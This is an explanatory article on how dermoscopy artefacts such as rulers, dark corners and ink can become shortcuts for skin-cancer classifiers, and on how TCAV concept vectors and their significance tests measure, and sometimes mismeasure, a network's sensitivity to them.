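# Testing medical image classifiers for reliance on dark corners, borders, rulers and other imaging artefacts

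## Imaging artefacts and how a skin-cancer classifier can come to depend on them

A skin-cancer classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a mole or other skin lesion and returns a diagnosis, usually as a probability. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of photographs labelled by doctors. Many of these photographs contain imaging artefacts, which are visible traces of how someone took or marked the picture, such as dark corners, a ruler or an ink line. Artefacts are not signs of disease, but if one appears more often beside melanomas (a dangerous form of skin cancer) than beside harmless moles, a network can learn to treat it as evidence of melanoma. Concept tests look for this in a trained network by finding a direction in its internal numbers that represents the artefact and checking whether moving along that direction changes the diagnosis.

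### How artefacts get into the pictures

Most of the photographs come from dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a lit magnifier called a dermatoscope. *Review of Non-Invasive Imaging Technologies for Cutaneous Melanoma* gives magnifications of 6 to 100 times. The outermost layer of skin reflects light, which hides the structures beneath it. Some dermatoscopes block the reflected light with a polarising filter, and those without one need a fluid between the lens and the skin. *Tips and tricks in the dermoscopy of pigmented lesions* recommends ultrasound gel, which is cheap and holds the instrument to the lesion. Gel also traps bubbles, and its edge can appear in the photograph as a bright ring.

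Dark corners appear because the lens is round and the picture is rectangular. Photographers can remove them by zooming in or cropping, as *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) notes, so only some images have them. Sometimes the dark area forms a complete black frame. Dermatologists introduce other artefacts deliberately when they lay a ruler beside a lesion to measure it, draw in ink to outline an area or mark the site of a biopsy (the removal of tissue for the laboratory), or stick coloured patches on the skin nearby. Hair also counts as an artefact because it hides parts of the lesion.

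Research on this problem often uses two image collections. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration released 25,331 dermoscopic training images in eight diagnostic categories for its 2019 contest (ISIC, 2019). ISIC credits the images to several sources, including the Medical University of Vienna and the Hospital Clínic de Barcelona. Derm7pt, published as the *7-point criteria evaluation Database*, includes 1,011 dermoscopic images from an atlas for training dermatologists. Its labels cover the seven-point checklist, which helps doctors decide whether a lesion needs a biopsy.

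Neither collection came with artefact labels. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labelled 3,466 images by hand for seven types of artefact. Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) used the same seven types in *DermArtifactDB*, a much larger resource built from 19,000 ISIC 2019 images, the 1,011 images in derm7pt and the 200 in PH2, a collection from one Portuguese hospital. They count an artefact as present if any part of it is visible, however small, and whether or not it touches the lesion.

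| Artefact | Enough for a positive label | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | One filament, even a fine or cut one | Ruler edges, scratches, linear pigment |
| Dark corners | One underexposed area touching the image border | Dark lesions that reach the border |
| Gel border | An arc of the bright ring | Dark corners, large bubbles |
| Gel bubbles | One bright round shape with a distinct rim | Small bright cysts inside the lesion |
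| Ruler markings | A single tick mark or part of an edge | Straight dark hairs |
| Ink markings | Any visible trace | Blue-grey pigment, dark hair |
| Patches | Any part of an adhesive marker | Coloured bubbles, ink, drapes |

Black borders have no separate row because they meet the criterion for dark corners. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) also groups black frames with darkened corners. Testing the two separately therefore means sorting the examples again.

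Two automatic detectors checked each image for artefacts, and a computer-vision researcher and a dermatologist each reviewed the cases where the detectors disagreed. For PH2, they reviewed every case. The two reviewers agreed on 94.3% of 10,711 decisions, a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect). Agreement was nearly complete for patches (1.00), rulers (0.98) and dark corners (0.96), but weaker for gel bubbles (0.76) and gel borders (0.69). These figures cover only the reviewed cases. In PH2, the experts disagreed with 5.5% of the labels on which both detectors agreed, so some errors of that kind probably remain in the two larger collections. The labels also don't record an artefact's size, so a sliver of shadow in one corner counts the same as a heavy black frame.

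By this count, hair appears in 56.8% of the ISIC 2019 images, gel bubbles in 37.2%, dark corners in 32.7% and rulers in 20.3%. In other collections, dark corners appear in 92.0% of PH2 images but only 1.7% of derm7pt images, where gel bubbles are the most common artefact at 76.2%. Counts also vary between studies of the same collection. Wegley and colleagues checked all 25,331 ISIC 2019 training images and found dark corners or frames in 36%, ink in 2.5% and rulers in only 14%. They used different tools on a larger set of images, and the single-tick-mark rule may have raised DermArtifactDB's ruler count.

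### From pixels to a diagnosis

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Its first layer combines the numbers in each small neighbourhood into new numbers, and later layers repeat the process, often dozens of times. The numbers a layer produces for an image are called its activations. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, activations roughly keep their position in the picture, so the top-left activations still correspond to the top-left of the photograph. The last layer turns the activations it receives into a score for each diagnosis. The network can be treated as two parts, split at some layer. If x is the image, f(x) the activations at that layer and h the function computed by the later layers, then the output is h(f(x)).

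Each layer combines its inputs using weights that are set during training. The training program compares the network's scores with the doctors' labels, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nothing in this procedure specifies that the scores should be based on the lesion rather than on other parts of the picture.

The gradient at a layer is a list of slopes, one per activation. If raising one activation by 0.01 raises the melanoma score by 0.002, the slope for that activation is 0.2. The gradient also gives the rate at which the score changes when all the activations move slightly in a chosen direction v. This rate, written ∇h(f(x)) · v, is the sum of each slope multiplied by the matching entry of v. When v represents an artefact, the rate is the network's sensitivity to that artefact for that image.

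Doctors use "sensitivity" in a different sense. A classifier's score becomes a decision about whether to biopsy once someone sets a threshold. *Diagnostic* sensitivity is the share of melanomas that score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that score below it. Lowering the threshold catches more melanomas but sends more harmless moles to the laboratory. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots diagnostic sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Diagnostic sensitivity is measured on patients, whereas sensitivity to a concept is a slope inside the network, so a classifier can have a high value for either one and zero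 for the other.

### How an artefact becomes a usable cue

Take an invented collection of 1,000 images in which rulers appear beside 30% of melanomas and 15% of benign lesions.

| | Melanoma | Benign | Total | Share that are melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 60 | 120 | 180 | 33% |
| No ruler | 140 | 680 | 820 | 17% |
| All images | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

A ruler in the image roughly doubles the chance that the lesion is a melanoma. A program that labelled images as melanoma only when they contained a ruler would perform poorly, with a diagnostic sensitivity of 30%, a specificity of 85% and an AUC of 0.575. But a network can still reduce its training error by slightly raising the melanoma score whenever a ruler is present, unless what it has learned about the lesion already accounts for the higher melanoma rate in those images.

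The correlation between ruler and diagnosis in this table is about 0.16, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Values from real images are close to that. In ISIC 2019 images, with other skin cancers left out, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, found correlations of 0.14 for rulers, 0.12 for dark corners, −0.10 for hair and −0.14 for patches. The negative values mean that hair and patches were more common beside benign lesions. These figures are approximate because classifiers had supplied the artefact labels. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites earlier work for a "strong correlation" of black frames and rulers with lesion type, but the correlations here are too small to support that description. In the 2020 hand-labelling study, the researchers called their correlations modest and offered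 two explanations for biased networks. Many weak cues might add up, or the bias might come from something no human would notice, such as a slight difference between cameras. They thought the second explanation more probable.

The area outside the lesion certainly contains information that a network can use. The same study reports that networks trained and tested on images with a black box covering at least 70% of the area still reached an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.86 on intact images. When the experimenters also replaced the background with an average one, the AUC fell to 0.60. The networks may have been using artefacts or the skin around the lesion.

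Researchers call this shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. Networks seem prone to them because, where several cues predict the label, training tends to settle on whichever is easiest to fit, and a straight, high-contrast ruler edge is easier than the texture of a melanoma. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that ordinary testing tends to miss the fault. Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same correlation, so the shortcut keeps earning marks. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues that had nothing to do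 with the sums.)

To expose reliance on artefacts, Bissoto and colleagues re-sorted ISIC 2019 so that the correlations between artefacts and diagnosis were strong but ran in opposite directions in the training and test sets. For rulers, the correlation was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in testing. A network trained normally scored an AUC of 0.58, barely better than guessing. Networks therefore do learn to use artefacts when the correlations are strong, but this experiment does not show whether they do so at a correlation of 0.14. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found that reliance on shortcuts depended on how strong the confounding in the training data was.

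An artefact becomes a confounder, and offers the network a shortcut, when it is associated with the diagnosis in the data without being evidence of the disease. If rulers appeared beside 18% of melanomas and 18% of benign lesions, the network could not use them to predict the diagnosis. A ruler could still cover part of a lesion and cause mistakes, but it would be a nuisance and not a confounder. Gel borders are a real example, since their correlation with the diagnosis in the ISIC 2019 training images was zero. Strictly, the confounder is whatever produces the association, such as a clinic that sees many melanomas and measures every lesion, but work on image classifiers often uses the term for the visible artefact. A confounding concept is a confounding artefact treated as something a human can name and look for.

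Whether an artefact is a shortcut depends on the collection of images. In derm7pt, almost no image has dark corners, so they can hardly separate melanomas from moles. A network that learned from the invented table to expect disease in 33% of images with a ruler and 17% of images without one would overestimate the danger throughout a clinic that puts a ruler beside every lesion. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes shortcuts this way, as separate expectations of disease that a model has learned for images with and without the cue.

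### Encoded, sensitive, reliant

A network can learn to rely on an artefact that correlates with the diagnosis in the data, but the correlation alone does not show that it has. Determining whether a particular network relies on the artefact involves three questions about that network.

An artefact is *encoded* in a network if someone can detect its presence from the activations of a layer, typically by training a small extra classifier on them. The hand-labelling study trained networks to detect each artefact and reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.98. Because those networks were trained only for this task, the result shows that the artefacts are easy to learn, but not what information about them a network trained on diagnoses retains.

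The output is *sensitive* to the artefact if the score changes when the activations move slightly in the direction that represents the artefact. Concept tests measure this sensitivity, which is the slope defined above.

A network relies on an artefact if its diagnoses of real images depend on whether the artefact is there. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, holds that stronger evidence of reliance requires changing the cue while keeping the clinical content fixed, breaking the link between cue and label, or comparing the same tissue under different imaging conditions. Experimenters have done the first of these with ink, rulers and dark corners.

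Networks that encode an attribute equally well can still differ in how much they rely on it, as a chest X-ray experiment suggests. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained many versions of a network to detect fluid around the lungs, and varied how much its activations revealed about the patient's age. They then compared versions whose activations predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. When patients with and without fluid had been matched for age in the training data, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life. When patients with fluid had been about eleven years older, it differed by 47% per decade. Age is not an imaging artefact, and uneven performance across ages is only an indirect measure of reliance.

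Sensitivity to an artefact also doesn't establish whether the diagnosis depends on it. Suppose the threshold for melanoma is 0.5, and moving an image's activations a small step towards "ruler" raises its score from 0.970 to 0.975. The slope is positive, but the diagnosis doesn't change. The score can also stay flat for a small step but jump when a real ruler is in the image, because the ruler moves the activations much further.

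## How a concept test turns example images into a score

The standard way to measure a network's sensitivity to an artefact is testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* for networks that are already trained. It leaves the network unchanged, and the concept does not have to be one of the network's output categories. An analyst who suspects that rulers influence a melanoma classifier supplies some pictures with rulers and others for contrast, picks a layer of the network, and gets a single score between 0 and 1 for the whole melanoma class.

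### Choosing the example images

The analyst defines the concept with a probe set of example images, made up of a positive set P that shows the artefact and a negative set N for contrast. The images can come from outside the network's training data, and the sets are usually small. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept, taken from a search engine. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the Captum software library, uses 120. In the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts*, Li advises using more than 50.

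The original procedure uses random images as negatives, but random dermoscopic images can contain artefacts too. About a fifth of the ISIC 2019 images show a ruler, so a random set of 50 negatives would include about ten with rulers. The concept and negative sets would then differ less sharply than if the analyst had removed those images. The analyst can also use a second concept as the negative set, for instance ink against rulers. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV, and it shows which of the two concepts the output responds to more. The choice of negatives matters because any other difference between the sets, such as a different mix of diagnoses, can also influence the vector.

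### Finding the direction

The analyst runs every probe image through the network up to the chosen layer and records the activations f(x). In a convolutional layer these form a grid, which the analyst flattens into one list. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, a late layer has 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 activations at each, so the list has 100,352 numbers. Each image is then a point in a space with that many dimensions.

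Next, the analyst fits a linear classifier that separates the points in P from those in N. It has one weight per activation, collected in a vector w, and an offset b, and it labels an image as showing the artefact when

w · f(x) + b > 0.

Logistic regression, a common choice, converts this sum into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(w · f(x) + b)), and adjusts w and b to bring the probabilities close to 1 for positive examples and close to 0 for negative ones. The points where the sum is exactly zero form the boundary between the sets. The vector w is perpendicular to that boundary (its "normal") and points towards the positive side. Dividing w by its length gives the concept activation vector:

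v = w / ‖w‖.

In an invented example, a layer has only two activations. Images with rulers cluster around (5, 6), and images without them around (2, 2). A boundary halfway between the clusters, at right angles to the line joining them, has the equation 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ − 5.3 = 0. The left side equals 2.5 at the centre of the ruler images and −2.5 at the centre of the others. The CAV is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1.

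This boundary depends only on the two averages, and some researchers compute CAVs directly from them. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) describe two such methods in *α-TCAV*. PatternCAV subtracts the average of the negative activations from the average of the positive ones. FastCAV subtracts the average of all the activations from the positive average. The FastCAV vector is a shortened copy of the PatternCAV vector, so both point in the same direction and give the same TCAV score. A fitted classifier can give a different direction because it also depends on how the points spread around their averages.

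### From the direction to a score

The analyst now leaves the probe images and turns to a set of images from the class of interest, here melanomas. For each one, the analyst computes the slope described in the previous section, now along the CAV. Its mathematical name is the directional derivative:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

Kim and colleagues define h as the logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts it to a probability. S(x) is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is greater.

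The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which S(x) is positive. If X is the set of images from that class,

TCAV score = |{x in X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|,

where the vertical bars mean "the number of images in".

Here are five melanoma images, with the CAV (0.6, 0.8) from the invented layer.

| Image | Gradient | S(x) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | Yes |
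| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | No |
| 3 | (0, 0.5) | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | Yes |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | No |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | Yes |

Three of the five values are positive, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Only the sign of each value affects the score. If the gradient of image 5 were (50, 50), its value would be 70 instead of 0.7, and the score would still be 3/5. If S for image 4 were −20 instead of −0.2, the score would also stay at 3/5, but the average of the five values would fall from 0.22 to −3.74. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses a "magnitude" version of TCAV that takes this average instead.

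A score of 0.6 therefore means that a small step towards "ruler" raises the melanoma output, by any amount, for 60% of these images. It does not measure how much rulers contribute to the diagnosis or the share of images that contain one, which may be zero. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a direction with no effect on any image scores 0, the same as one that lowers the output for every image, because values of exactly zero count as not positive. Values close to zero can also change sign when the CAV shifts slightly, which makes some scores unstable.

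Studies also differ in which images they count. Kim and colleagues use images labelled as members of the class, while *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* uses images that the network assigns to the class. For a melanoma classifier, only the first method includes the melanomas it missed.

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) replace the slope with a finite step. They compute h(f(x) + αv) − h(f(x)), usually with α = 10 and with h as the probability, and count how often the result is at least zero. This can catch some effects that a slope misses, but the step still follows a straight line chosen by the analyst, and a real ruler may move the activations along a different path.

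### Layers where the score can only be 0 or 1

The example gave a fraction because the gradient differed from image to image. The gradient varies because the later layers contain non-linearities, operations whose slope depends on their input. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

If no non-linearity follows the chosen layer, the rest of the network computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, h(a) = u · a + c, where a is the list of activations and u and c are fixed. The gradient is then u for every image, so S(x) = u · v is also the same for every image. The score is therefore 1 if u · v is positive and 0 otherwise. For the five melanomas, it would be 5/5 if they all had the gradient (2, −1) and 0/5 if they all had (1, −1).

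*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 because only averaging and a weighted sum come after it, so the gradient of the logit, u, is the same for every image. Using the probability instead of the logit does not help in a network that only separates melanoma from everything else. If p is the probability of melanoma, the gradient becomes p(1 − p)u, which varies in length between images but always points the same way.

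Averaging over many CAVs can still give a fraction in such a layer. If 21 of 30 vectors score 1 and nine score 0, the average is 0.7, but this is the share of vectors that scored 1 and doesn't measure how melanomas differ from one another. With their finite-step version, Pfau and colleagues found that scores moved gradually further from the midpoint as the layer approached the output, which they attribute to the rest of the network becoming more nearly linear. A score of 0.95 in a late layer and 0.65 in an earlier one is therefore not good evidence that the artefact matters more in the late layer.

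### Comparing the score with random vectors

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if nothing meaningful distinguishes them. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted classifiers for 148 everyday concepts, such as cars and dogs, with 50 positive and 50 negative images each. Every classifier separated its own training images perfectly. This is expected because, with 100 points in so many dimensions, a separating boundary almost always exists even for arbitrary labels. A CAV fitted to arbitrary labels also has a TCAV score, which may be well above or below 0.5.

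Kim and colleagues guard against this by training the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random negatives each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and reduce false alarms with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses.

Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores with those of actual random vectors. The procedure has four steps:

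1. Draw a number of random image sets, N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on.
2. Train one concept CAV per random set, always with the same positive set: P against N₁, P against N₂, and so on. They usually train 30.
3. Train random CAVs by setting the random sets against each other, such as N₁ against N₂.
4. Compute a TCAV score for every vector, and compare the two groups of scores with a two-sided Welch's t-test. They count a concept as significant if p is below 0.01.

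Welch's version of the t-test allows the two groups to have different spreads. Its statistic is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the mean score of a group, s its standard deviation and n the number of vectors in it. "Two-sided" means that the test can detect scores below those of the random vectors as well as above them.

The null score is the mean score of the random CAVs, and it is usually close to 0.5. If N₁ against N₂ gives the vector v, swapping the two sets gives −v, which turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3 as long as no slope is exactly zero. The order of the sets is arbitrary, so the scores average out near 0.5. A concept score significantly above the null score indicates positive sensitivity, and one significantly below it indicates negative sensitivity.

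Suppose 30 ruler CAVs have a mean score of 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 30 random CAVs have a mean of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Then t is about 3.6 and p is below 0.001, so the ruler concept passes the test. If both standard deviations were 0.30, the same means would give a t of about 1.5 and a p of about 0.13, and the concept would fail. With 500 vectors in each group instead of 30, t would be about 6.3 and it would pass. Significance depends partly on how many vectors the analyst trains, and a significant difference may be small.

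Repeating the test with new negatives also does not correct bias in the positive set, which all the concept CAVs share. If most of its ruler images came from one hospital, that bias would affect every vector and could produce consistent and significant scores.

Pfau and colleagues found a more serious problem with the t-test. They tried TCAV on pairs of concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, such as colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks, and got a significant result in every layer they examined. They count all of these as false positives, although nobody knows for certain that the network ignores colour when it recognises an apron. Their explanation is that the scores of null vectors do not follow the bell-shaped distribution that the t-test assumes, and that the test underestimates their spread.

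They propose a permutation test instead. It shuffles the concept labels among the probe images, trains a vector on the shuffled labels, and repeats this up to 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose score is at least as far from 0.5 as the real vector's score. Combined with their finite-step score and a correction for multiple tests, the permutation test produced no false positives on the same pairs. But with TCAV's own slope-based score and no correction, it still flagged 60% of the shark results. A significant t-test alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is sensitive to an artefact.

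### What the accuracy of a CAV measures

The accuracy of the linear classifier that supplies the CAV is the share of probe images it labels correctly. The classifier can fit its training images perfectly even when the labels are meaningless, so its accuracy has to be measured on images held back during fitting. Kim and colleagues held back a set one third the size of the training set. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Nicolson and colleagues put the usual range at 80 to 95%.

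High accuracy on held-back images is evidence that the layer encodes the artefact. Accuracy varies with the layer's depth and the concept. Kim and colleagues found that it was high for colours throughout a network, but rose in later layers for objects and people.

A CAV's accuracy does not show whether the output depends on the encoded information. In the invented layer, the CAV (0.6, 0.8) could separate ruler images from the rest perfectly. But if the melanoma output had the gradient (0.8, −0.6) for every image, S(x) would be 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and moving the activations towards "ruler" would not change the output.

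Accuracy also doesn't show that the vector represents the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images that did not contain a concept but that the classifier had mistaken for positives, and trained a second classifier with these as its positive examples. The second classifier still recognised the real concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier. Both had presumably learned the surroundings in which the concept tends to appear, such as roads for cars. A vector labelled "ruler" could likewise reach a respectable accuracy by responding to something that often accompanies rulers.

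Low accuracy is also ambiguous. The layer may not encode the concept, or may encode it in a form that no flat boundary can separate. Or the probe set may be too small, or its labels too inconsistent, for the classifier to find a boundary that exists.

### Evidence from the original experiments

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks whose use of captions they could also measure another way. They built a training set of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a caption written in each picture. In one version, the caption always matched the picture. In others, a random word replaced it with a fixed probability. They trained four networks at different levels of this noise, then tested them on pictures without captions. If a network had relied on captions, its accuracy would fall.

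For cabs, all four networks used the picture more than the caption, even when the caption was always right. For cucumbers, the balance between the two varied with how often the captions were wrong. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern in both classes. In a separate experiment, 50 people looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The caption experiment supports TCAV, but it covers only four networks and a large, uniform artefact that is easier to represent than a shadow in one corner.

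The same researchers also tried TCAV on a network that graded diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, the signs doctors look for scored high and an irrelevant sign scored low. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also scored high. This was consistent with a known error, as the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2.

### An early use on skin lesions

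In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020), Lucieri, Malik and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier used the same signs as dermatologists, not whether it relied on artefacts. They knew of no earlier work that had applied concept-based explanations to skin-lesion networks. They used an existing network from the RECOD Lab at the University of Campinas in Brazil, which distinguished melanomas, ordinary moles (naevi) and seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless wart-like growths). It was one of seven networks in a combined system that had ranked first for melanoma in a 2017 contest.

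Their probe images came from PH2 and from the 823 melanomas and naevi in derm7pt. Both collections include labels for clinical signs.

| Concept | Appearance | Images in derm7pt | Images in PH2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | Grid of pigmented lines, even (typical) or uneven (atypical) | 335 typical, 216 atypical | 84 typical, 116 atypical |
| Streaks | Lines extending outwards from the lesion | 96 regular, 237 irregular | 30 in all |
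| Dots and globules | Small round spots of pigment | 300 regular, 390 irregular | 54 regular, 59 irregular |
| Regression structures | Fine grey-blue dots, or areas paler than the surrounding skin | 233 | 25 |
| Blue-whitish veil | Blue patch with a whitish haze over it | 182 | 36 |
| Asymmetry | Uneven outline, structure or colour | Not labelled | 31 on one axis, 52 on two |
| Colours | Three or more in one lesion | Not labelled | 39 |

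Kim and colleagues had often used pictures of isolated textures or objects as positive examples, but Lucieri and colleagues used whole dermoscopic images. They contrasted images that showed a sign with images from the same collection that didn't. They worked at a single layer, mixed_6h, and trained 20 CAVs per concept on different random splits of the data. They also trained 50 random CAVs by assigning arbitrary labels to other ISIC images, excluding melanomas and naevi, and compared the two groups using a two-sided t-test with a threshold of 0.05. Since the random CAVs came from a different pool of images, a significant difference could partly reflect differences between the pools.

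The concept classifiers were not very accurate. On derm7pt, they all did significantly better than the random ones, though the researchers conceded that the accuracies "might not seem very high". On PH2, many were "relatively mediocre" and close to the random baseline, which the researchers attributed to the small number of positive examples. They dropped PH2 concepts whose classifiers were less than 55% accurate. This cut-off is lenient, since a classifier that just passes it still mislabels about 45% of images.

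The TCAV scores nevertheless agreed well with dermatology. For derm7pt, typical pigment network, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules had a positive influence on the naevus output. Atypical network, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, regression structures and the blue-whitish veil had a negative influence. The pattern was reversed for melanoma. In PH2, asymmetry on two axes and three or more colours favoured melanoma. Lucieri and colleagues concluded that the network uses disease-related concepts "in the correct way".

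The scores support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to. The reversal between naevus and melanoma adds little evidence, because training encourages a network to lower one output when it raises the other. The labelled signs also correlate with the diagnosis. For example, images with a blue-whitish veil are more often melanomas than images without one, so the "veil" vector may also reflect everything else that distinguishes melanomas, and any such vector would tend to raise the melanoma output. A network that responds to the right clinical signs may also respond to rulers and dark corners, a possibility Lucieri and colleagues did not test.

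## What a concept vector captures besides the artefact

A concept vector points towards whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones. In a vector labelled "ruler", that difference may also include ink, brighter images or the ruler's usual position along the bottom of the frame. The TCAV score then combines the network's sensitivity to rulers with its sensitivity to everything else in the vector, and a significance test cannot separate them.

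### Entanglement with other concepts

Nicolson and colleagues call a vector entangled if it also responds to a second concept. Take a ruler vector v and a second probe set made for ink. The ruler vector is entangled with ink if

f(x⁺) · v > f(x⁻) · v

for every image x⁺ that shows ink and every negative example x⁻ in the ink set. In other words, the ruler vector ranks all the ink images above all the others. Few real vectors would meet a condition that allows no exceptions, so the researchers also plot the products for both groups and look for a shift between them.

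A quicker check compares two vectors directly, through their cosine similarity:

cos(v₁, v₂) = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. An ink vector of (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 with the invented ruler vector (0.6, 0.8), while an ink vector of (0.8, −0.6) has a similarity of 0. Nicolson and colleagues train several vectors per concept, each with different random negatives, and average the similarity over all pairs between two concepts. They also compare each concept's vectors with one another to measure how well they agree, which gives a reference for judging the similarity between different concepts.

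High similarity between a ruler vector and an ink vector suggests that the ruler vector also responds to ink, but low similarity does not rule this out. A fitted classifier's weights may not point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations, so a ruler vector can be at right angles to an ink vector and still respond to ink. A direct test is to compare the ruler vector's dot products with the activations for images with and without ink.

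To study entanglement under controlled conditions, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a collection of computer-generated images. Each image contains four objects, and each object has a colour, a shape and a texture. The simple version has three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus) and three textures (spots, stripes and solid). The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles". The researchers trained a small convolutional network on each of three variants:

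| Variant | Rule | Similarity of the red and triangle vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All combinations are equally likely | No positive association |
| 2 | Only triangles can be red | Small and positive |
| 3 | Only triangles can be red, and all triangles are red | Close to that of a concept with itself |

The vectors for different colours tended to point away from each other. An object can have only one colour, so the "red" vector also stood for "not green" and "not blue".

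The researchers then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first variant, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. In the second, red also had a high score, although colour is not part of the class definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 images with striped triangles in the 5,000-image test set. Nicolson and colleagues infer that the network probably does not use red, and that entanglement made red's score misleadingly high.

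The accuracy is weak evidence for that inference. In the second variant, every red striped object is a triangle, so a network could raise its "striped triangles" output whenever it finds red and stripes on the same object, rely on shape only for green and blue objects, and still get every test image right. Perfect accuracy would count against the use of red only if red sometimes indicated the wrong answer, which it never does in these images. The network must recognise shape without red to identify blue and green triangles, but that only means it could classify the images without using red. A better test would use red striped squares, which this variant excludes. If they raised the "striped triangles" output more than green striped squares did, the network would be using red.

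The probe images make the red score hard to interpret in any case. Every object in a "red" example was red and had a shape and texture found in the dataset. In the second variant, those objects must all have been triangles. A vector fitted to them would partly represent triangles even if the network represented colour and shape separately, so red could score highly whether or not the network used it. The experiment shows that TCAV cannot distinguish these two cases, but it does not establish whether the network used red.

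Concept vectors derived from photographs of real scenes overlap in similar ways. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the vectors most similar to "sidewalk" were those for bicycles, roads and hedges. Many of the hedge examples included a path beside the hedge. A ruler vector could likewise capture ink markings if clinics that measure lesions also tend to mark them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, advises that classifiers fitted to activations be used only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses. It suggests testing those hypotheses with counterfactual data, which show how the output responds when the concept changes.

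### What the negative examples contribute

The positive examples define the concept, but the negatives influence the vector just as much. This is easiest to see for PatternCAV, the method that subtracts the average negative activations from the average positive ones. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, give its expected value as

E[v] = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations of the populations that supply the positive and negative examples. Two concepts with the same negatives have the same μ₋ subtracted from them. If the negatives are unusual in some way, both vectors will point away from that peculiarity and so look alike.

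Suppose a layer has three activations, which respond to brightness, rulers and ink. The averages for four groups of images are:

| Images | Brightness | Ruler | Ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| With rulers | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| With ink | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Clean, from the same camera | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, from a darker camera | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With negatives from the same camera, the ruler vector is (0, 3, 0) and the ink vector is (0, 0, 3), and their similarity is 0. With negatives from the darker camera, they become (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3), and their similarity rises to 16/25, or 0.64, although the ruler and ink images have not changed. If the melanoma output depended only on brightness, with a gradient of (1, 0, 0) for every image, both new vectors would get a TCAV score of 1. The analyst would conclude that rulers and ink both raise the melanoma output, although neither affects it. Repeating the test with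 new random negatives would not correct this error if they all came from the darker camera.

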